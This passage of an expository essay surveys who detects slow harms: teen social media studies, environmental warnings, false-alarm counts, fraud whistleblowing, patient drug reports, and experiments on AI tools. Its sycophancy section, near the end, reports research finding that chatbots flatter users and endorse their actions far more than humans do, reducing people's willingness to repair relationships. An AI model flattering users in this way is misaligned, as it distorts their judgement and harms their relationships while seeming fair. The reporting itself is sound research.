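In August, about a week into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. It also promised new limits for children, including a cap on daily use and no push notifications during school hours. Béjar had testified at the trial that Meta put profit ahead of safety and, according to Ortutay, pointed out that the company earns nothing from people while they are off its platforms. The larger sum reported in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) is a penalty for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook and does not concern mental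 health.

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the platforms had harmed one person. It could be right about her even if the average teenager is unaffected, because a few people can be badly harmed without noticeably changing the average. The settlement ended the Oakland trial before the jury reached a verdict. These cases therefore concern the last stage of detection, when people who report harm are believed, and can't settle the scientific dispute.

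### Does social media harm the average teenager?

Twenge and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argue that social media harms teenagers' mental health. They point out that depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, began to rise in several countries in the early 2010s, when teenagers were moving their social lives onto smartphones. They also find that teenagers who use social media heavily are more often depressed, and that this link is stronger for girls.

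Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, two psychologists then at Oxford, reached a very different conclusion in 2019. They analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in Britain and America and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Researchers must choose, for example, which questions to combine and which other factors to adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of versions of the analysis instead of picking one. They compared the average link between technology use and well-being with the link between eating potatoes and well-being. Twenge and Haidt replied that the analysis had combined social media with television and other screens, which would dilute any harm specific to social media, and had combined girls with boys.

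The 0.4% figure sounds more reassuring than it should. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users and half are light users, and that well-being follows a bell curve. The figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, which would put the two groups' average well-being about 0.13 standard deviations apart. If 10% of the light users were depressed, about 12.4% of the heavy users would be. If social media caused the whole difference, it would account for about 24,000 extra depressed teenagers in every million heavy users.

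Social media may have caused none of the harm attributed to it. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a 2024 review of Haidt's book that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found small effects, inconsistent ones or none. She wrote that surveys following the same teenagers over time suggest that young people who already have mental health problems turn to social media more. Haidt replies to such arguments that social media changed the lives of whole peer groups. A girl who deletes Instagram still has friends who spend the evening on it, so comparing users with non-users would miss part of the harm.

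More surveys of the same kind are unlikely to resolve this. Allcott and colleagues applied standard survey analysis methods to their own data and compared the results with those from their experiment. The survey methods gave biased results, and the direction of the bias was unpredictable, so it could have misled either side.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, identified a group of young people who were not on Facebook because they could not join. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages, because it had few servers and wanted to seem exclusive. Joining required an email address from an approved college. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

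The researchers identified Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey, collected between 2000 and 2008. They measured how mental health changed at colleges that received Facebook and subtracted the change over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed. For example, if depression rose from 25% to 28% in the first group and from 25% to 26% in the second, the method would attribute two of the first group's three points to Facebook, because the second group's one-point rise must have some other cause.

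Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to depression rising from about 25 to 27 students in every hundred. The effect was largest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics already put them at higher risk. It was also larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. These students may have compared themselves unfavourably with classmates whose parties they could now see. After Facebook arrived, students also changed their beliefs about how much their classmates drank, but not their beliefs about other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time.

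The method assumes that mental health would have followed parallel paths at all the colleges if Facebook had never existed. That is open to doubt because the first colleges to get Facebook were more selective and their students already had worse mental health. Different starting levels alone would not bias the results, but the method fails if the trends would have differed anyway. The researchers checked for earlier trends and tried several other statistical methods. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes much of the evidence in this field as hopelessly confounded but calls this study one of the few with a strong design.

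The health survey did not record which students used Facebook, so the study compares colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not, rather than users with non-users. The result therefore includes any harm to students who never joined, which makes it a partial answer to Haidt's objection about peer groups. But Facebook had no news feed in 2004 and 2005, and college students are older than most of the teenagers the dispute is about.

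Almost all of these data existed by 2008, but the study appeared 14 years later. As with the Washington agency's records on opioids, someone first had to think of combining two sources. The researchers reconstructed 675 of the launch dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page. Outsiders often have to work this way. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and her colleague Nathan Matias complain that technology firms obstruct access to essential data.

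### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also turn users into non-users by paying them to leave. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The researchers randomly assigned 2,897 people to groups, and their main analysis covered those who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would leave for $102 or less. Compared with those who stayed, people who left reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher and knew less about the news.

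The break made people's views of Facebook more critical in some ways and more favourable in others. Most of those who left said that leaving had been good for them. Several weeks later they were using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, and they asked for somewhat less money to give it up again. They had also become more aware of some of its benefits. This is the best evidence from social media that distance changes a user's judgement of the technology. But some may have returned less often just because they had lost the habit, and people who were paid to leave may want to believe that leaving did them good.

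The 2020 election experiment was about 20 times larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Allcott and colleagues paid 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about leaving, which reduced but could not remove the expectation effects that Stone complained of. The researchers then surveyed participants on how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

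| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where it would move the median user, in percentiles | From 50th to 52.4th | From 50th to 51.6th |
| Group with the clearest improvement | People aged 35 and over | Women aged 18–24 (0.111) |

The Facebook result is statistically strong, but the Instagram result is not significant once the researchers allow for the 61 outcomes they tested. They had not planned the comparisons by age and sex in advance, so the figure for young women needs confirmation, although it fits the concern that prompted the dispute. The improvement was not significantly larger for heavier users. If they were suffering much greater harm without noticing it, we might expect a sample this large to show some sign of it.

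Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all of them were adults. Those who left Instagram switched all the time they saved to other apps, so the experiment compared using Instagram with using apps such as TikTok and YouTube more than with being offline.

A further limitation resembles Kehoe's problem of contaminated comparison groups, because people who leave Facebook still live among people who use it. They escape its direct effects but may miss invitations and jokes, and if its arrival made everyone lonelier, they remain lonelier. The experiments can therefore show what someone might expect from leaving, but not how people would feel if Facebook had never existed, and the two effects could even be opposite.

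### What users would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students two questions in 2023. The first was how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The second was whether they would rather leave things as they were or have all participating students at their university, including themselves, deactivate. Students could ask for money to accept the group deactivation or give up money to make it happen. Students who did not use the platform answered only the second question, about other people's accounts.

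| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for users to leave | $65 | $39 |
| Non-users who would pay for users to leave | 83% | 56% |

The two answers are consistent if quitting alone is worse than staying. Suppose a month in which nobody has TikTok is worth zero to the average user. The user would pay $24 for that, so a month on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24. The user would have to be paid $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without TikTok must be worth −$24 − $55, or −$79. Staying is the smaller loss, so the user sensibly stays, which Bursztyn and colleagues call a collective trap. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 for staying and −$53 for quitting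 alone.

Actual non-users of TikTok valued its presence among their classmates at −$65, close to the −$79 that users expected. So non-users are also exposed to social media's effects, through exclusion. Like the workers in Dayton, who were exposed to lead, they are not a clean comparison group.

The study's main lesson for detection is that users' behaviour can hide a problem they have noticed. A company that looked only at usage, or at how much people would need to be paid to give the product up, would conclude that users were happy with it. Students who used TikTok every day needed about $23 more to quit on their own than less frequent users did. Yet many users, when asked, said they wanted the platform to disappear altogether.

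Non-users' stronger criticism doesn't mean that they were better at recognizing harm. People who dislike TikTok are less likely to join it, and people it excludes have their own reason to wish it gone. The Instagram sample also included only 25 non-users, so the 56% represents 14 people. Wanting everyone to leave a platform isn't evidence that it damages health, since some students may just have resented the time they spent on it.

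The users' figures have weaknesses too. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more, but 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The mass deactivation never happened, because the researchers could not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, though participants in the Instagram study had on average given it a 45% chance. Students who were asked the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them, so a general dislike of phones can't explain the results.

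### Harm to oneself and harm to everyone else

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of 1,391 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Of these, 48% said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said it had a mostly negative effect on them personally.

One reading is that teenagers can't see how social media harms them. That would be unsurprising if the harm is about as small as the experiments suggest, because nobody could notice a move from the 51.6th to the 50th percentile of emotional state, particularly over several years of growing up. A teenager who has had a phone since age 11 doesn't know what they would have been like without one, but can see friends staring at their phones.

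Alternatively, teenagers may be exaggerating the harm to others. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison gave the name "third-person effect" to people's tendency to believe that the media influence others more than themselves. Researchers have since found it for advertising, violent television and many other kinds of media. Teenagers also hear constantly from parents, teachers and the news that social media is bad for their generation, so some of the 48% may be repeating that message.

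The trend doesn't favour either reading. In 2022 the figures were 32% for people their age and 9% for themselves, and both have since risen by about half. If the warnings had affected only what teenagers said about others, the figure for themselves should have risen less. But teenagers may have become better at noticing harm to themselves, or quicker to blame social media for ordinary unhappiness.

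Both answers could also be accurate, because Pew asked about teenagers as a group in one question and about the individual in the other. If social media badly hurts 14% of teenagers and has little effect on the rest, every teenager could correctly say that its effect on their age group is mostly negative, while only 14% would say this of themselves.

To find out who is mistaken, researchers would have to compare how people think social media affects them with how much they improve after leaving it. Two findings provide a small clue. In Pew's survey, 25% of girls said that social media had hurt their mental health, compared with 14% of boys. In the 2020 experiment, women aged 18 to 24 improved most when they left Instagram. If that result holds up, the users most likely to report harm are similar to the group in which researchers measured the most harm.

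## Counts across many cases: who raises alarms and how often they are right

Leaded gasoline and OxyContin are well known because the people who warned about them were right. A historian who picked other cases could reach a different conclusion, so it helps to count. Researchers have counted who raised alarms, or how many alarms were true, for environmental hazards, health scares, corporate fraud and the side effects of medicines. Hardly anyone has counted both for the same group of people, and we would need both counts to work out how often outsiders are right.

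### Who warned first about environmental hazards

The best-known collection of true warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, in 2001, contained 14 case studies (edie, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*), and the second, in 2013, added 20 more (PreventionWeb, *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*). Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume, describes all the cases in the first as false negatives, meaning that early warnings existed but nobody acted on them. The first volume's editors also looked for cases of needless precaution and asked industry representatives to suggest some, but none seemed suitable.

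The collection can therefore show only what sort of people gave true warnings, and it is biased even on that question. The editors asked for *scientific* warnings, so workers who noticed their colleagues were ill but never reached a scientist may not get credit.

The cases below, taken from the two volumes, show the variety of people who gave early warnings. They are not a random sample, so the proportions can't be generalized beyond these cases.

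| Hazard | Who gave an early warning | Their position | Warning | Major response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Experimenters with sore eyes and burned skin | Users | 1896 | International safety advice, 1928 |
| Asbestos | A factory inspector | Independent | 1898 | 1960s and 1970s |
| Mercury waste at Minamata, Japan | A doctor at the factory's hospital | Employed by the polluter | 1956 | Factory stopped releasing it, 1968 |
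| DBCP, a pesticide | Toxicologists working with its makers | Dependent on the makers | 1961 | American restrictions, 1977 |
| CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans | Two academic chemists | Independent | 1974 | International treaty, 1987 |
| TBT, a paint additive for boats | French oyster farmers | Exposed through their oysters | Late 1970s | French restrictions, 1982 |
| Gaucho, an insecticide used on sunflowers | French beekeepers | Exposed through their bees | 1994 | French suspension, 1999 |

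Users were the first to notice the danger of X-rays because burns soon followed exposure. The European Environment Agency found that obvious short-term effects came before slower ones, sometimes by decades, for six of the hazards it reviewed: sulphur dioxide, radiation, benzene, asbestos, TBT and PCBs. This was also true of leaded gasoline, which made factory workers hallucinate long before anyone measured its effect on children's IQ. People exposed to such a product can raise an early alarm, though usually about the fast effect. CFCs and mad cow disease had no obvious short-term effects. Nobody could feel the ozone layer thinning, and two chemists predicted it from the way CFCs break down high in the atmosphere.

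Two of the seven early warnings came from people who depended on the company responsible. Hajime Hosokawa, the doctor at Minamata, told the local health office in 1956 about patients with a strange disease of the nervous system. Three years later he mixed the factory's waste into a cat's food, and the cat developed the same disease. His employer kept the result secret. In 1961, toxicologists published evidence that the pesticide DBCP shrank rats' testicles. Regulators acted only in 1977, in response to infertility that workers at a California plant had noticed among themselves.

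The agency's cases also suggest how lay knowledge complements expert knowledge. British slaughterhouses widely flouted the rules for keeping risky cattle offal out of meat, which their workers knew but senior officials did not. Swedish farmers knew how to keep livestock healthy without routine antibiotics, which showed that a ban was practical. In both cases, lay people had seen what happened in practice and did not need to work out what caused a disease.

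Lay people may be worse at that second task. The editors warn that lay views may be more prone to some errors than expert views, and give the example of asbestos workers who were reassured by the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party. Fishers can also be less cautious than other people about shrinking fish stocks, even though they know the sea well.

Experts made a different mistake. They relied on a single discipline. Doctors used to immediate illness shaped the early safety standards for asbestos and radiation, and neglected cancers that took decades to appear. The assessment of MTBE, a chemical that American refiners added to gasoline, relied on knowledge of engines and air pollution and largely disregarded available information about the risk to groundwater.

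Independent observers also made such mistakes. The people who set aside the satellite's readings of a depleted ozone layer had no stake in selling CFCs, and neither did the British Antarctic Survey, which announced the ozone hole in 1985 using data from ground instruments. The two groups differed in what they thought plausible. In the 1970s, American and British officials had the same evidence that scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, might be linked to a human disease, but only the United States kept infected animals out of food. The two governments seem to have differed in their thresholds for acting.

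### Eighty-eight alarms that critics called false

Critics of precaution argue that collections like this one leave out cases where governments restricted something harmless. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples of needless regulation. They found 88 and checked each against the reports of international scientific panels, or national panels if there were no international ones, with journal articles as a last resort.

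They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. A regulator had to have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Sorting the 88 cases by the labels in Hansen and Tickner's later list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
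| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that no regulator acted on | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Harmless in one respect but not in others | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner found four false positives in 88 cases, or about 5%, and conclude that false positives are rare and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions. But most of the cases came from a few books by people who thought society worried too much, so the study measured how often those critics were right about needless regulation, not how often alarms are false. Measuring the latter would require a list of alarms that includes those everybody now accepts were true and those everybody has forgotten.

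The two conditions also keep the count of false alarms low. It leaves out false alarms that regulators sensibly ignored, and it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If every unresolved case and every unregulated alarm turned out to be false, the total would rise from four to 47, or 53% of the list. That is an extreme assumption, but the true figure could lie almost anywhere between four and 47.

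Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected to how the team had decided that a risk was real. Cox argued that they had treated disputed statistical associations as proof of cause, and regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements. For dioxin, for example, they had relied on assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow. With such criteria, a researcher could label nonexistent risks as real and would then find few false positives, however many there were.

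Hansen and colleagues replied in the same journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They published their categories so that others could try, but they remain confident that there are few genuine false positives.

Some of their labels support Cox. They list homocysteine, a substance in the blood, as a real cause of clogged arteries, although large trials had found by 2010 that lowering it with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks. But they also err against precaution, listing the link between mad cow disease and its human form as unresolved although most scientists accept it. Cox's objection shows that the figure of four is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the true number is large.

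The four false positives came mostly from officials and scientists. In 1976, a new strain of influenza infected 12 soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them. It resembled the strain that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. Government advisers recommended vaccinating the whole population. Only one committee member suggested storing the vaccine until the epidemic appeared, and the suggestion got little attention. About 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine seems to have caused a rare nerve disease in roughly one in every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients.

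Scientists found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and only later learned that it probably doesn't in people. The Department of Agriculture prepared for a crop disease that did much less damage than the department expected. Officials stopped approving irradiated food after animal studies suggested harm, though consumers' reluctance later helped to keep it off the shelves. These cases don't show that outsiders make fewer mistakes. Officials can turn their own false alarms into regulations, but outsiders must first convince an official, which they probably fail to do with most of their false alarms.

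### Which early warnings turned out to be true

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, examined 31 health warnings about technologies from 1948 to 1971, including fluoridated water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. Edward Lawless had collected these cases as public controversies in 1977, when the outcomes of many were still unknown. This makes them a better sample than a list of warnings that proved right. With several more decades of evidence, Mazur judged that 18 were true and 13 were false.

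He then recorded features that people could have seen at the time: where the alarm came from, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it. The source mattered most. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates.

Warnings that appeared on their own were also more likely to be true than warnings that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats, perhaps because people who have just read about one threat are quicker to suspect another. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had worked hard to promote were true about as often as those that received routine coverage.

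Mazur's result counts against the idea that campaigners outside science are the best judges of harm. But it measures how often alarms are right, which depends on the threshold for raising them as well as on sensitivity. Scientists must usually satisfy colleagues and a journal before announcing a hazard, while campaigners can announce one immediately. A higher threshold could explain much of the scientists' advantage, as it did the insider's in the earlier invented example. Mazur's cases also leave out real hazards that nobody had publicly warned about, so they can't show which group missed more.

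The source that brought a warning to the press may not have been the first to notice the harm. Mazur also judged whether a warning was true by the consensus scientists eventually reached, which could favour warnings from scientists if they are slow to accept other people's.

The number of false alarms is also uncertain. Hansen and Tickner took seven of their 88 cases at least partly from Mazur's book, and they class two of the seven, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, as real risks. Reclassifying both as true warnings would raise the share of true warnings in Mazur's sample from 58% to 65%.

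*Resources*' review of *True Warnings and False Alarms* discusses Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about the insecticide DDT. She had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her warning also came soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. It should have looked doubtful by both of Mazur's tests, but DDT did harm wildlife. The tests may help regulators decide which warnings to check first, but using them to dismiss warnings would have ruled out Carson's.

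### Parents, MMR and autism

The best-known false alarm of recent decades looked credible by Mazur's main test. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues at a London teaching hospital described 12 children with bowel and developmental problems in the Lancet, a leading medical journal. The parents of eight of them linked the onset to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. According to Hansen and Tickner, parents or doctors recalled the first signs of autism appearing within two weeks of the injection. Wakefield and his colleagues did not claim to have proved a connection, but he publicly called for single vaccines instead of MMR.

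The parents were users in the sense that they had chosen the vaccine for their children, and they knew those children far better than any doctor did. But they had no comparison group. British children usually had their first MMR injection early in their second year, at about the age when parents tend to notice signs of autism. Suppose 1,000 children a year first show signs at random points in the 12 months after the injection. Even if the vaccine has no effect on autism, about 38 of them will show signs within a fortnight of the injection. Those 38 families would remember the injection, and a doctor who met 12 of them could easily believe there was a pattern.

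Large studies compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children. One, published in 2002, followed about 537,000 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine. By Hansen and Tickner's count, ten of the original paper's 12 remaining authors withdrew its interpretation in 2004. The Lancet retracted the whole paper in 2010.

Wakefield was not independent either. He had no stake in selling MMR, but lawyers preparing to sue its makers had been paying him, which gave him a stake in its being harmful. Some of the families had also come to him through the campaign against the vaccine. The alarm did damage, as the share of English two-year-olds vaccinated with MMR fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless exclude this case from their four false positives, because no government restricted the vaccine.

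In the late 1960s, a patient's mother helped doctors in Boston identify the cause of a rare vaginal cancer in several young women. She asked whether it could be DES, a synthetic hormone she had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. The doctors compared eight patients with 32 other young women born at about the same time and in the same hospitals. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, but none of the other 32 mothers had.

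The mother in Boston and the parents in Britain offered much the same evidence, a memory of a treatment that came before an illness. Nobody could have told from their position or sincerity which of them was right. Researchers found out in both cases by checking the suspicion against people who had not had the treatment.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Researchers know more about who exposes corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They began with lawsuits by shareholders, removed those that looked frivolous, and read through news reports and legal documents to find out who had brought each fraud to light. A draft from 2007 is still often quoted, and its figures are slightly different:

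| Who brought the fraud to light | 2007 draft | 2010 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 13% |
| The media | 14% | 13% |
| Auditors | 14% | 10% |
| The SEC, which regulates financial markets | 6% | 7% |

Employees exposed more frauds than the auditors or the SEC, whose job it was to look for them, but there are also far more employees. Suppose each company has 20,000 employees and 20 auditors. If the employees expose 17 frauds for every 10 that the auditors expose, each auditor is nearly 600 times as likely as each employee to expose one. This comparison is unfair to employees, though, because most of them never see the accounts.

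Many employees who knew about a fraud had good reasons to keep quiet. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost some of their responsibilities. But under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money the government recovers. The government pays many medical bills, so these rewards are most often available in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere.

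Health-care workers may find fraud easier to see, but the difference is large, and the researchers found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. If rewards were the reason, many employees in other industries had probably noticed fraud and said nothing. The rewards would then have improved the later stages of detection, where people decide whether to speak, without making anyone more observant.

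The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about a different kind of fraud, mostly theft by employees. Its 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries. Tips uncovered 43% of them, more than three times as many as internal audits, while external audits uncovered only 3%. About half of the tips came from employees and about a fifth from customers. The members chose which cases to report, so the exact figures may not apply to fraud in general, but they also suggest that much fraud is detected by people who happen to see something.

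Both counts include only frauds that somebody exposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under much closer scrutiny after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. From the extra frauds this exposed, they estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. Fraud also differs from most slow harms because the people who commit it know what they are doing, so some insiders always have the evidence and the main problem is getting them to disclose it. That was partly true of OxyContin, but rewarding disclosure will achieve little when nobody in a company has noticed the harm.

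### What patients report that doctors leave out

Medicines offer the most direct comparison between users and professionals, because both can report suspected side effects to the same regulator. Professionals don't report most of the side effects they could. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). The studies compared the number of reports with the number of reactions researchers found by other means, and in the typical study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. At that rate, 30 reports of a side effect would represent about 500 cases.

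Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, as a way for doctors to report suspected drug reactions. Patients across the country have been able to use it since 2005. Pressure for the change had grown after a 2002 BBC programme about the antidepressant paroxetine (Seroxat). Viewers sent the BBC more than 1,000 emails, many about how hard it was to stop taking the drug. Charles Medawar, Andrew Herxheimer and colleagues analysed the emails and found vivid accounts of sensations like electric shocks in the head. These accounts were clearer than doctors' reports, which had often reduced such experiences to a vague medical term and so made the pattern harder to recognise. The emails can't show how common the problem was, because the viewers had just watched a critical programme.

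Anthony Avery and colleagues (2011) evaluated the first two years of patient reporting for the National Health Service. Patients sent 5,180 reports and health professionals sent 20,949. Patients typically listed more suspected drug reactions in each report, described them in greater detail and more often explained how they affected daily life. The share of serious reports was similar in both groups. Patients also tended to report different drugs and reactions than professionals did.

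To look for new side effects, the researchers compared how often a reaction appeared in reports about one drug and in reports about all the others:

proportional reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 5% of the reports about a drug mention hair loss, compared with 1% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5. Analysts usually treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal worth investigating if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation. The other drugs serve as a makeshift comparison group, which is useful because nobody knows how many people had the reaction and didn't report it.

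When Avery's team added the patients' reports to the professionals', they found 47 signals of serious reactions that the professionals' reports alone had not revealed and that were missing from the drugs' official product information. Some signals visible in the professionals' reports disappeared, but fewer than were gained. Suppose 4 of 100 professional reports about a drug mention a reaction, compared with 2% for other drugs, a ratio of 2. If patients send another 100 reports and only one mentions it, the share falls to 2.5% and the ratio to 1.25, assuming the figure for other drugs stays at 2%. An analyst who looked only at the combined reports would miss that signal, so it is safer to examine the two groups separately as well as together.

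In *The value of patient reporting to the pharmacovigilance system* (2017), Pedro Inácio and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of patient reporting and similarly concluded that patients contributed new information about side effects and described their severity and effects on daily life in ways that complemented professionals' reports. This fits the earlier calculation that two observers together catch more real harms when they make different mistakes.

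The 47 signals were only suspected side effects, and patients can mistake a coincidence for a cause, as the parents did with MMR. To compare the two groups' judgement, researchers would need to follow each group's signals for years and count how many proved true. But a regulator that accepted reports only from professionals would not have known about these 47 suspicions, and so could not have investigated them.

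## Experiments and surveys on what users notice

Unlike a regulator reading patients' reports, researchers running an experiment can measure what a tool does to people and also ask those people what they think it did. If the measurements and the users' answers differ, the users have misjudged the tool's effects.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It involved 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers forecast how much time AI would save before they started, and estimated how much it had saved after the study. Economists and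 machine-learning experts also made forecasts.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Change in time taken | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

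The programmers barely changed their minds after using the tools for weeks, and still thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The experts, who took no part in the work, were even further off, although they knew the study's design and the projects involved.

The measured times were the programmers' own reports of how long they spent on each task. They could time their work well enough, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Random assignment supplied that comparison. With only 16 people, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

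The slowdown applies only to the tools of early 2025 and to experts working on code they knew very well. AI can now complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). Tasks took the original group 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect.

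METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

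This can distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 25%, but if the programmer holds back the three tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will find a saving of only 10%. Researchers who studied lead struggled to find anyone unexposed, whereas here it was easy to create a condition without AI, but users didn't want to be in it.

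METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent thought that AI had made them three times as fast and had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. Seven people said in answer to at least two of the questions about value that AI had multiplied it by ten or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

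METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They use AI too, but they knew that programmers in the earlier trial had misjudged its effect. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious, or their work may differ from that of the other groups. If METR is right, people can correct for this kind of error without giving up the tool. Researchers can rarely check such estimates, because the 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that both surveyed people and measured them on the same outcome.

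### Advice that flatters

People can also misjudge what a tool does to their relationships. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments, they then gave people either a flattering or a critical reply about a quarrel.

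In the first two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. The table compares participants who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
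|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". A company that judged its chatbot by such ratings would mistake the flattery for an improvement. The participants had little chance of noticing the effect, because each saw only one kind of reply and couldn't know how they would have felt after the other.

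People who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought it came from a human, but it swayed them just as much. The effects also remained after the researchers controlled for familiarity with AI. So sceptics who seldom use chatbots may be about as easy to flatter as people who use them every day. The forum's readers were best placed to spot the problem in the imagined quarrels because they weren't involved in them.

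The experiments have no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. In the third experiment, some participants may have been right to stand firm. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of distorted judgement, but nobody had a real relationship at stake.

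### Feeling that you have learned

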